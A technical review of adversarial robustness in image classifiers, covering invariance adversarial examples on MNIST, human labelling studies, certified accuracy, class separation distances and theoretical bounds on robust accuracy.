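A theorem by Mangal and colleagues shows exactly where the condition enters. Let VRA be the certified accuracy of a model F at radius ε. Let 𝒟 be the distribution of unaltered images and 𝒟′ any distribution that an attacker can produce by changing each image by at most ε. Then

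$$\mathrm{VRA}(F,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;\mathrm{Acc}(F,\mathcal{D}')$$

where Acc is accuracy against the true labels of the perturbed images. A model with a certified accuracy of 87% would thus be right on at least 87% of images whatever an attacker did within the budget. One step of the proof replaces the true label of the perturbed image with that of the original. This is valid only if the true label is constant within ε of every image in the data, which the theorem assumes. It also assumes that images of different classes in the data lie at least 2ε apart.

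Mangal and colleagues call these assumptions mild. They cite evidence that classes in real data sets are well separated, and argue that this makes a constant true label feasible. But the distance between images in a data set does not determine how people would label the images that lie between them. Suppose every image in a data set has two pixels, with the left pixel either 0.3 or 0.9 and the right pixel always 0. The two classes lie 0.6 apart, which is enough for a budget of 0.3. But raising the left pixel from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the true class. The guarantee therefore fails even though the separation condition holds, because the true label is not constant within the budget.

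Tramèr and colleagues also found extra invariance errors on MNIST even in models trained with small budgets. The trade-off argument does not predict this, because a budget below ε*(x) does not force a model to make errors.

### Distances that are good enough

One could also dispute the argument's second premise, that some harmless change is larger than a class-changing one. No distance metric matches human judgement perfectly, but one might match it closely enough that such cases hardly matter.

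Lp norms do not match how people perceive changes to an image. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to strengthen a change to a photograph until they just noticed it, and kept the data of the 42 who passed all the attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, one change affected 288 red values scattered at random, and another affected 288 red values around the eyes. The median worker noticed the scattered change at a strength of 62 out of 255 and the change around the eyes at 37. Any Lp norm assigns the same size to two perturbations that change equally many values by equal amounts, so no choice of p can explain the difference. Of the measures they compared, the L3 norm fitted best, ahead of a distance based on a neural network. However, the workers judged whether a change was noticeable, and people can notice a change long before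 it gives the image another class.

Learned distances are the more serious candidates. LPIPS, the best known, runs two images through a neural network and compares the network's activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS to define the permitted changes, because nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently.

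But an attacker can search for the mistakes of a learned distance just as for those of a classifier. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes an attack that moves an image as far as possible towards a very different one, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results look unlike the original to people, despite the small LPIPS distance. A version of LPIPS that compares many randomly transformed copies of the two images resisted the attack much better. Mangal and colleagues add that an attacker could fool the classifier and the learned distance at the same time, so a certificate that relied on such a distance would prove nothing.

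Average fit is therefore the wrong test for a worst-case distance measure. A single class-changing image inside the ball makes a perfectly robust model wrong on at least one image. Still, a distance that admits few such images forces few errors, and it can also require robustness to many more harmless changes than an Lp norm does. The trade-off argument still holds in principle, but it matters less in practice as distances improve.

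### A radius for each image

The label-changing distance varies between images. In the two-pixel case, it is 0.45 for an image with a left pixel of 0.05 and 0.2 for an image with a left pixel of 0.3. A budget of 0.3 is safe for the first image and too large for the second. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) notes that even a perfect classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to the boundary between two classes, so nobody should expect the same radius of robustness everywhere.

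*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) criticizes the standard definition of robustness mainly for using the same radius at every point. In its example, one group of points lies close to the opposite class and another lies far away. A large radius makes the balls around nearby points of opposite classes overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both points. A small radius gives the distant group less protection than it could easily have. The paper proposes robustness regions that are larger where the classes are farther apart.

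This objection is correct about the standard score, which applies one budget to a whole test set. But the argument concerns a single image, so none of its three premises assumes a common budget. If the two-pixel image x has its own radius of just under 0.2, the ball excludes every class-changing perturbation, but it also excludes a class-preserving rise of 0.9 in the right pixel. To include that change and exclude a rise of 0.2 in the left pixel, the permitted size must depend on the direction of the change as well as on the image. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* proposes a distance with this property.

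The remaining option is to reject the third premise and let the model change its label inside the ball. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) does this by alternating between perturbations that keep the true class and perturbations that may change it. The method uses the model's own prediction in place of the oracle's answer, because asking people to label every training image would be far too slow. The difficulty behind the lemma remains, because the method can tell a harmless change from a class-changing one only as well as the model it is training can.

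## Human labelling experiments on MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out how often a perturbation budget is large enough to change an MNIST digit's true label. They altered test digits with an algorithm and by hand, asked 40 people to label the results, and checked how often several models agreed with those people.

### How the attack alters a digit

The algorithm doesn't draw a new digit from nothing. It copies parts of a real one from the MNIST training set. Under the L0 norm it works in six steps:

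1. Take a test digit, for example an 8, and collect all the training digits that have a different label.
2. Rotate each of these by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Such changes should not affect which digit people see, and they make it likelier that some digit will line up with the 8.
3. Pick the transformed digit that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the paper's example, this is a 3.
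4. Mark every pixel whose value differs by more than 0.5 between the 8 and the 3.
5. Sort the marked pixels into clusters, using a standard method called spectral clustering. The example has three clusters.
6. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8, which gives eight candidates here, and choose among them with a generative network (a network trained to produce digits), which scores how plausible each candidate is as a member of the new class.

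The last two steps remove unnecessary changes. In the example, only one of the three clusters is needed. One candidate does not pass for a 3, another does but has extra pixels at the bottom, and the best candidate makes only the change needed. This refinement halved the number of changed pixels on average. The successful images differ from their originals in an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, with a median of 25.

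The L∞ version is simpler because every pixel has its own allowance. The researchers chose the target digits, so a 1, for example, always becomes a 4 or a 7. The algorithm finds the closest transformed digit of the target class and moves every pixel towards it as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.3, a blank pixel that should receive ink rises only to 0.3, and an inked pixel that should become blank falls only to 0.7, so the old strokes remain more than twice as strong as the new ones. With a budget of 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the new strokes are much closer in strength to the old ones.

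Both versions take minutes per image and suit only data sets like MNIST, where comparing two images pixel by pixel makes sense. For a second set of images, the researchers built an editor that enforces the norm limit. One researcher used it to alter 50 random test digits until each seemed to show something else.

### How often people changed their label

Each of the 40 evaluators labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered MNIST digits and half drawn at random from the altered images. The table shows how often the researchers counted the label as changed under their 70% rule.

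| Images | Human label changed |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

These rates are lower limits on how many digits can change class within the budget, because the attack may have missed some. Most MNIST digits therefore appear able to change class within a budget of 0.4, and at least a fifth or a quarter within the customary budget of 0.3.

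Editing by hand barely raised the rate at 0.3 but more than doubled it at 0.4. This suggests that the budget prevents most class changes at 0.3, whereas at 0.4 many are possible but the algorithm fails to find them. A more skilful editor might still do better at 0.3.

The rates also depend on how the researchers counted votes, and the published numbers are inconsistent. For the L0 images, the 2020 paper reports that under the 70% rule, 55 of 100 digits got a new label, 34 kept the old label and 18 reached no consensus, which adds up to 107. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, a first version of the same study, gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, although its table of success rates also has 55%. For the L∞ images at 0.3, the 2019 paper reports 14 changed labels in its text and 21% in its table.

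The most likely explanation is that the tables count every image whose most common label was new, and that only 48 and 14 images met the 70% rule. The models' scores support this. One model agreed with people on 5% of the L∞ images at 0.3 whose most common label was new, which fits one image out of 21, whereas one out of 14 would be 7%. If this is right, the 70% rule gives 48% for the L0 attack and 14% for the automated L∞ attack at 0.3. About one digit in seven, rather than one in five, would then change class at the customary budget. Even the lower rate contradicts the assumption that none do.

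The precursor that Jacobsen and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2019 reports that some pairs of digits are easier to attack than others, and concludes that it may be hard to choose a single radius for the whole data set. It did not include a budget of 0.4 or hand-edited images.

### How often models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models on the altered images. One is an undefended ResNet-18, a standard image network. L0 Sparse defends against changes to a few pixels using a sparse Fourier transform. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") has one generative model per digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS is a variant for images reduced to black and white. The last two are the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, one for an L∞ budget of 0.3 and one for an L2 budget of 2.

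The table shows how often each model gave the label that people gave.

| Model | Unaltered | L0 | L∞ 0.3 | L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 99% | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 99% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 99% | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| L2 adversarial training | 99% | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks images changed in a way, or by an amount, that the defence was not designed for. The defence made no claim of robustness to these changes, but people still disagree with the models' labels.

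Apart from the first column, the table covers only images whose human label changed. A model that always repeated the original label would score 0%, and a model that labelled digits as people do would score close to 100%. The percentages are based on only 55, 21 and 37 images, the numbers out of 100 whose human label changed, so a score of 14% at 0.3 means 3 images out of 21. A model that disagrees with the human label may also have switched to a third digit, in which case the image is not an invariance adversarial example.

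Ranking these models by robust accuracy gives a very different order from ranking them by agreement with people. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, the network adversarially trained for that budget has a robust accuracy of 92%, but it agrees with people on none of the 21 images whose label changed. At 0.4, Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% and agrees with people on 8% of such images. The undefended network has a robust accuracy of 0% at both budgets, yet it agrees with people more often than any of the defended models.

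ABS's designers wanted it to resemble human perception. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that the smallest changes that fool ABS are large under every norm it tested and often make sense to a human viewer. This does not mean that ABS changes its answer whenever people do, and on the L∞ images it mostly kept its answer when people changed theirs.

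Most models agree with people more often at a budget of 0.4 than at 0.3, though one might expect agreement to fall as the budget grows. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if two changes both alter the human label, the smaller one is less likely to alter the model's answer, which makes it the stronger invariance attack.

The claim that every robust model does worse than an undefended one depends on which undefended network is used. In the 2019 paper, the undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images, slightly less than ABS (58%) and the L∞-trained network (56%). On the L∞ images it scored 0%, like nearly all the others. In the 2020 paper, the undefended model scored 80% on the L0 images and 33% on the L∞ images. The five defended models have identical L0 scores in both papers, so the images were probably the same and the undefended network was different. To isolate the effect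 of robustness training, the networks should differ only in that training.

### Raising the training budget

Tramèr and colleagues also ran this cleaner comparison. They trained networks with the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used, at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. They then tested each network against projected gradient descent, scoring its predictions against the original label as usual.

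| Training budget | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

Networks trained with larger perturbation budgets agreed with people less often on the invariance images. The same was true of networks trained under the L1 norm, which sums the absolute changes to all pixels and served as a stand-in for L0. As the L1 budget rose from 5 to 15, robust accuracy against changes to 25 pixels rose from 41% to 65%, but agreement with people on the L0 invariance images fell.

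The network trained at a budget of 0.2 resists almost no attacks at 0.3, so its robustness ends near its training budget. Yet on invariance examples with perturbations of 0.3 or more, it agrees with people less often than an undefended network does. Even training at around 0.1 increased the errors. Robustness training therefore made the network less responsive to meaningful changes well beyond the perturbation sizes at which it had become robust.

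These findings are compatible because the two tests explore different directions. Projected gradient descent searches for the direction in which the smallest change alters the network's prediction, which is seldom the direction of another digit. An invariance image moves towards a real digit of another class. A network can therefore change its prediction after a small perturbation in the first direction but keep it after a large one in the second.

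The trade-off argument does not predict the errors at the smallest budgets, since perturbations below 0.1 can probably change the true label of only a few MNIST digits. The sweep suggests that adversarial training has a separate effect, though it covers only one architecture and the same small sets of images. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced this effect, but the networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

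### A model with a proof

The certified model, whose proven accuracy is 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4, is the clearest example of a misleadingly high score. Tramèr and colleagues ran it on all 100 of their automatically generated images at 0.4, including those whose human label had not changed, and it gave the original MNIST label for 96% of them. This is above 87% because the certificate is a lower bound on accuracy and the attack was not designed to fool the model.

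When they scored the same answers against the human labels, accuracy fell to 63%. (The paper's introduction gives 60%, without explaining the difference.) People had relabelled 37 of the 100 images, so a program that simply repeated the original labels would also have scored 63%. On the hand-edited images, the certified model scored 12%. People had changed their label on 88% of these, so repeating the original labels would again have given the same score. Tramèr and colleagues describe 12% as no better than chance, which is numerically fair for ten classes, but the model was consistently giving the old answer, as its designers had proved it would.

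The proof is valid, but it shows only that the model's output stays the same under every perturbation within 0.4. For that output to be correct on every perturbed image, the true label must stay the same too. No calculation on the network can establish this, and the human labels show that it is false for most digits at this radius.

If the true label changes within the certified radius, the certificate guarantees a mistake, because the model must still give the old label. An ordinary network might respond to the new strokes and classify the altered image correctly.

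If the hand-edited digits are typical, 88% of test digits have a class-changing image within 0.4. The certificate covers 87% of test digits, so at least 75% belong to both groups. For each of these, the model is certain to mislabel at least one image within the budget. By this rough estimate, its worst-case accuracy at 0.4, measured against human labels, would be at most 25%.

### Training on invariance examples

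If training on ordinary adversarial examples makes a network resist them, training on invariance examples might help too. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They generated 500 invariance images with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues and had ten people label them. The most common answer for each image became its training label.

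They tested their networks on 10,000 unaltered digits, 100 images made by projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 0.3, and 100 hand-edited images. They attribute the hand-edited images to Tramèr and colleagues, whose paper mentions 50. A network's answer on a hand-edited image counted as correct if it matched the human label.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Perturbed digits (L∞ 0.3) | Invariance images |
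|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then invariance images | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Standard, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows come closest to replicating the 2020 result. With the same architecture, adversarial training at 0.3 cut accuracy on the invariance images from 80.0% to 57.9%. Rauter and colleagues trained their own networks but reused the test images, so the comparison does not test whether a different editor and group of people would produce similar images.

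Training first on one kind of example and then on the other worked badly. The adversarially trained network gained 9 points on invariance images but lost 37 on perturbed ones. Mixing both kinds in each training round gave a better compromise, although the resulting network did not beat the standard network on invariance images or the adversarially trained one on perturbed images. Rauter and colleagues compared the three by weighting the two scores by how often an attacker would use each kind. The mixed network scores highest if invariance examples make up between 43% and about 90% of the attacks. Outside that range, one of the other two is better.

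The scores also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the mixed network scored 87% on perturbed images and 76% on invariance images, well above its final scores. Rauter and colleagues therefore suggest stopping training early, but choosing when to stop based on the test scores will overstate how well the method works on new images.

Their result on labels may be the most useful. They also trained networks on 500 images with the label that the algorithm supplied, which they describe as the label of the starting image. The standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy on invariance images fell from 57.9% to 28.0%. Automatic labels will often be wrong. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, people changed their label for 21% to 55% of the automated images, depending on the norm and the budget. Giving every image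 its old class would mislabel those, and giving every image the new class would mislabel most of the others. Training of this kind therefore needs people to label the images, which is practical for 500 digits but hard to extend to a large data set.

Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, report a result that is hard to interpret without knowing which labels they used. Their method adds a penalty that pulls an altered image towards its original in the network's internal representation and pushes it away from digits of other classes. They report that the penalty raised accuracy on MNIST invariance images from 85.67% to 87.80%, with almost no loss on perturbed images. But they apply the penalty to invariance images too, which treats an 8 that has become a 3 as if it were still an 8. They also do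 not say whether they scored accuracy against the original labels or human ones. If they used the original labels, the gain would mean that the network became more invariant, which is the problem they set out to fix.

### Small samples and one data set

There is good evidence that invariance adversarial examples exist within customary MNIST budgets, because people gave dozens of the altered images a new label. The percentages are much less certain. The 88% figure is 44 changed digits out of 50, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 76% to 94%. For 13 out of 50, the interval is about 16% to 40%, so the sample is too small to tell whether editing by hand beats the algorithm at a budget of 0.3.

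Another weakness is the small number of votes per image. Forty people each labelled 50 altered images, giving 2,000 answers. If all the altered images were in the same pool, there were at least 350 of them, and each got fewer than six answers on average. With five voters, the 70% rule requires four to agree, so one person's answer can decide whether a digit counts as changed. The paper also doesn't specify whether evaluators could answer that an image shows no digit. If they could not, they may have assigned a digit to some images that didn't show one.

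A single researcher edited the digits, knowing what the study was meant to show. This matters less than it might because other people labelled the images, and they did not know which ones the researcher had altered unless the change was obvious. The researcher's skill and the choice of target digit do still affect the rates.

The main limitation of the results is that they come from MNIST. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, because almost all of its pixels are either black or white and its classes are well separated. The usual budget for photographs is also at most about a tenth of the MNIST budget, and a rate measured at 0.3 on digits cannot be used to estimate the rate at 8/255 on photographs.

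No later study seems to have repeated the labelling with new editors, new digits and more evaluators. Rauter and colleagues came closest. They had ten people label 500 new images, but used the answers for training and did not report how often the label had changed.

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) also compared robust models with people, but on images made in a different way. Each image started as random noise and was adjusted until one MNIST model classified it as, say, a 7 and another as a 3, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 such images and 100 ordinary ones. ABS predicted their ratings best. Mądry and colleagues' L2-trained network came fourth of nine, and their L∞-trained network did significantly worse. No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

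The order of the models differs from that in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, where the L2-trained network agreed with people least often on the L0 images. A model's agreement with people depends heavily on how the images were chosen, so a ranking from one kind of altered digit should not be treated as general. Both studies support Golan and colleagues' narrower conclusion that a model can be robust within a large ε and still classify images very differently from people.

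Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) extended this method in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* to four ImageNet models adversarially trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the models disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two models' answers. Each model matched people on about half of the pictures (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be 50%, because every possible answer agreed with exactly one of the two models, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

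Reznik and colleagues' test of 17 other robust models is more telling, because the pictures were not made to fool those models. The models agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of the pictures, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. However, all the models were robust, so the gap cannot be attributed to adversarial training. The study also did not limit how far a picture could lie from any starting image, so it measures disagreement with people in general, not how often a class changes within a perturbation budget.

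## Why data sets let classifiers become too robust

For most test digits, the certified MNIST model gives the same prediction throughout a budget large enough to change the true class. A model that does this is over-robust. Training a network to predict "3" all around each 3 and "5" all around each 5 should lead to a contradiction wherever a 3 lies close to a 5. Tramèr and colleagues therefore ask how an over-robust model can fit its training images, and why it also does well on new ones.

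### Limits that come from the data alone

Some budgets are so large that no classifier can have high robust accuracy, whatever people see in the images. Under an L∞ budget of 0.5, a uniform mid-grey image is within the budget of every image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier gives the grey image only one label, so it fails the robustness test on every image with a different label. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of the largest class. This limit is 10% on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, and about 11% on MNIST, where 1 is the most common digit and a classifier can reach the limit by labelling every image 1.

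At smaller budgets, particular pairs of images can still clash. Suppose x and x′ have different labels and lie at a distance of 2ε or less. Let m be the image halfway between them, in which every pixel value is the average of the two. It is within the budget of both:

$$\|m-x\|=\|m-x'\|=\tfrac12\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon$$

If two images x and x′ have different labels and an image m is within the perturbation budget of both, the classifier can give m only one label, so it cannot be robust at both x and x′. For example, if x and x′ differ only in one pixel, which is 0.2 in x and 0.7 in x′, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can set that pixel to 0.45 in either image and produce the same m.

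For a robust classifier to fit the training data, Tramèr and colleagues require only that no two training images of different classes lie within ε of each other. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the image halfway between two training images lies within ε of both if they are 2ε apart or less. Images of different classes must therefore be more than 2ε apart.

If all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, their ε-balls never touch. Some classifier can then give every point in a ball the label of the image at its centre, even if people would label some of those points differently.

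### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label under the L∞ norm. The last column is half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, which is the perturbation budget at which the allowed regions around two such images first meet.

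| Data set | Budget they call typical | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every row, half the distance is larger than the budget. This also holds for MNIST at the usual budget of 0.3, though the margin is much smaller than the one in the table. It fails at 0.4 because the closest pair of training digits is less than 0.8 apart.

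Yang and colleagues cleaned the data slightly for these measurements. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, so the distance between the copies is zero and no classifier can get both right, even without an attacker. They removed both copies and one very noisy image from the training set of 73,257 images. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicated pairs and two noisy images.

They then proved that separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and returns the class with the smallest distance. Suppose different classes lie at least 2r apart, and an attacker moves an image of a 3 by less than r. The altered image is less than r from the original but more than r from every member of any other class, because those were all at least 2r from the original. The classifier therefore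 still returns "3".

Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these data sets, and that robust networks lose accuracy in practice because of their training methods. As evidence, they note that robustly trained networks do much better on their training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods they tried.

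Their proof is correct, but it requires the distance to every image in a class, including images nobody has collected. They acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, confirmed that the classes are separated, but found that a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training image under the L∞ norm got 21% of MNIST test digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 test photographs wrong. (Their table labels these figures "accuracy", but their text treats them as error rates, which is far more plausible for CIFAR-10.) The distance between classes does not help if a test photograph of a frog is far from every training photograph of a frog. In every data set they measured, two images of the same class could be 1.0 apart, the largest L∞ distance possible.

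Park and colleagues infer that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixel data after all. Their test does not fully support this, because ordinary networks classify these photographs far better than a pixel comparison does. The test does show that separation alone is not enough to build a good classifier.

### The images that a data set leaves out

The separation argument covers only images in the data set or others like them, which is its more important gap for over-robustness. The nearest image of another class in a data set can be much farther away than the nearest possible one. No MNIST test digit lies within 0.812 of a training digit from another class. Yet people gave a new label to about a fifth of the test digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered within 0.3 by algorithm, and to about a quarter of those they altered by hand.

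The L∞ norm makes this gap especially wide on MNIST. If every picture in a data set were purely black and white, any two different pictures would be at an L∞ distance of 1, so the 2ε rule would permit every budget below 0.5, regardless of what the pictures showed. MNIST digits are close to black and white, so a large distance between a 3 and a 5 mostly means that one has ink at some pixel where the other doesn't. An altered digit can have grey strokes, which put it between the 3 and the 5.

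If someone turns a training 3 into a recognisable 5 within a budget of 0.3, the new image is at most 0.3 from a 3 and at least 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437 from every training digit of another class. The classifier from the proof must therefore label the image "3", which is wrong, even though the classifier is perfectly accurate and robust on the data set.

Adding that 5 to the data set with its human label would reduce the smallest distance between classes from 0.737 to 0.3 or less. The largest budget at which a classifier could fit every image would then be at most 0.15. MNIST allows a larger budget only because it lacks such images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute their absence to preprocessing that centred and straightened the digits and made them nearly binary. They suspect that even an infinitely large data set prepared this way might not contain their invariance adversarial examples.

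Half the class separation is therefore an appealing but poor guide to a meaningful budget. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, use it as the budget for each data set. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the customary 8/255. They add random noise up to that size to the test images and treat any loss of accuracy as avoidable in theory, because the classes remain separated. They acknowledge that this budget is unrelated to what people can perceive. That may do little harm with random noise, which rarely creates a new object in an image, but the same budget would be much harder to justify for an attacker who chooses each change.

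### Bounds on the best possible score

#### Counting the clashes

One close pair of images from different classes hardly affects a score, so it is more useful to know how many images are in such pairs at a given budget. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) worked this out for two classes in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*. Optimal transport finds the way to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for matching two images of different classes that lie within twice the budget of each other, and 1 for matching any other pair.

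The calculation finds the largest number of clashing pairs that can be formed using each image at most once. Any classifier makes at least one error on each pair. With 2,000 images in each class and a maximum of 400 pairs, any classifier makes at least 400 errors on 4,000 images, so its robust error is at least 10%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that when there are two classes, some classifier achieves this limit.

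They computed the smallest possible error for classes 3 and 7 of three data sets, using 2,000 training images per class. Under the L∞ norm, this error on the MNIST digits was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5. At that budget, the best possible accuracy fell to 50%, because every image can be changed to the same grey image and the two classes are equally large. On CIFAR-10, the smallest possible error rose above 0 only after a budget of 0.2, more than six times the customary one. Yang and colleagues cite this kind of result in support of their own. The two are consistent, because a clash among all ten classes of CIFAR-10 can occur from a budget of 0.106, while clashes among 4,000 images of only two classes require a larger budget.

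With L2 budgets, the trained networks always did worse than the best possible classifier, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Adversarial training failed completely above budgets of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that their bound can help decide whether a budget is big or small. The bound can show that a budget is too big for any classifier to handle, but not that it is small enough to preserve the true labels. For MNIST, the bound was still about 0 at an L∞ budget of 0.4, although people gave a new label to 88% of the hand-edited digits at that budget.

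Later work has extended the method. For example, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives explicit formulas for the least possible error under attack.

#### Estimating the overlap

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) derives a much tighter limit from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach when some inputs could belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. If 30% of such photographs show dogs, the best answer is "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

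They argue that robustness adds to this unavoidable error. Requiring a classifier to give an image's label to its whole neighbourhood is like smearing each class over the neighbourhoods of its members, so classes that barely overlapped then overlap more. They illustrate this with Moons, an artificial problem with points in two interlocking crescents, whose exact distribution they know. Smearing with an L∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. From the overlap they calculated that certified accuracy at that radius could not exceed 85.72%, and a network they trained for certification reached 84.24%.

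At an L∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, their limit on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 is 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method of 2023. The limit falls as the budget grows.

These numbers seem to contradict the separation argument, according to which some classifier could score 100% on the CIFAR-10 images at budgets more than ten times as large. The two calculations differ in what they treat as the data. Yang and colleagues consider a fixed collection of images, while Zhang and Sun consider a smooth distribution from which new images could come. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun had to estimate that distribution using kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each known image and adds the bumps up. A few thousand images per class cover almost none of a 3,072-dimensional space, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the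 bumps are. The Moons limit therefore deserves more confidence than the CIFAR-10 limit.

The proof that robust training aims at the smeared distribution also has a weak step. It starts by requiring the classifier to be right at every point in an image's neighbourhood, which is the definition of robustness. It then replaces this requirement with smearing's average over the neighbourhood, without justifying the change.

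Zhang and Sun have a good reply to the claim that real classes are cleanly separated. Cameras and compression lose information, and when people re-annotated CIFAR-10 to make the CIFAR-10H data set, more than a third of the images had no single fixed label. A data set that records one label per image hides this uncertainty, and it can't be detected from the distances between classes.

### Features that survive a change of class

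The distances explain how an over-robust model can fit its training data, but not why it also labels new test images correctly. A model could fit widely spaced images by memorizing them, but it would then do badly on new ones. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the data must contain over-robust features. These features predict the label well and hardly change under large perturbations, but people don't use them to recognise the class.

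They built a small artificial problem to show how this can happen. Each input is a list of numbers. A hidden class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the numbers depend on it as follows:

- The first number, x₁, is z/2. The true class is the sign of x₁, so the oracle looks at nothing else.
- The second number, x₂, equals z with the probability given below and −z otherwise.
- The remaining d numbers are very noisy and have an average of only z/√d.

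$$\Pr[x_2=z]=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac1k\Big)$$

The constant k describes how varied the inputs are. In the real world k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. Tramèr and colleagues model a data set as a sample whose collectors left out unusual cases, which makes k = 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99.02% of the time. They also let the recorded label be wrong with a small probability δ, since people make mistakes when they label data.

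A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ gives the same answer under attack with an L∞ budget of 0.99, because the attacker can lower x₂ from 1 to 0.01 but cannot change its sign. The same attacker can change the true class, since moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1 takes a change of only 0.6. The next table compares this classifier with one that uses only x₁ and therefore always matches the oracle. It assumes that 1% of the recorded labels are wrong.

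| Score | Looks at x₁ | Looks at x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | 99% | 98% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.4 | 99% | 98% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.99 | 0% | 98% |
| Worst case against the true class at ε = 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

According to the published lemma, the accuracy of the x₂ classifier is above 1 − α/2, which is 99% here. The lemma does not account for the labelling errors, which lower this figure to 98%.

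The two classifiers perform almost identically on unaltered inputs, so ordinary test accuracy does little to show which one is wrong. At a perturbation budget of 0.99, the wrong one's robust accuracy is 98 points higher. A training method that maximizes robust accuracy will therefore choose x₂, and the resulting classifier will score very well on any test set cleaned up in the same way.

The grey-image limit of 0.5 is for inputs from 0 to 1, but the inputs in this problem run from −1 to 1. When they are rescaled to the usual range, the x₂ classifier is robust up to 0.495, just under the limit, and the true class can change at 0.25.

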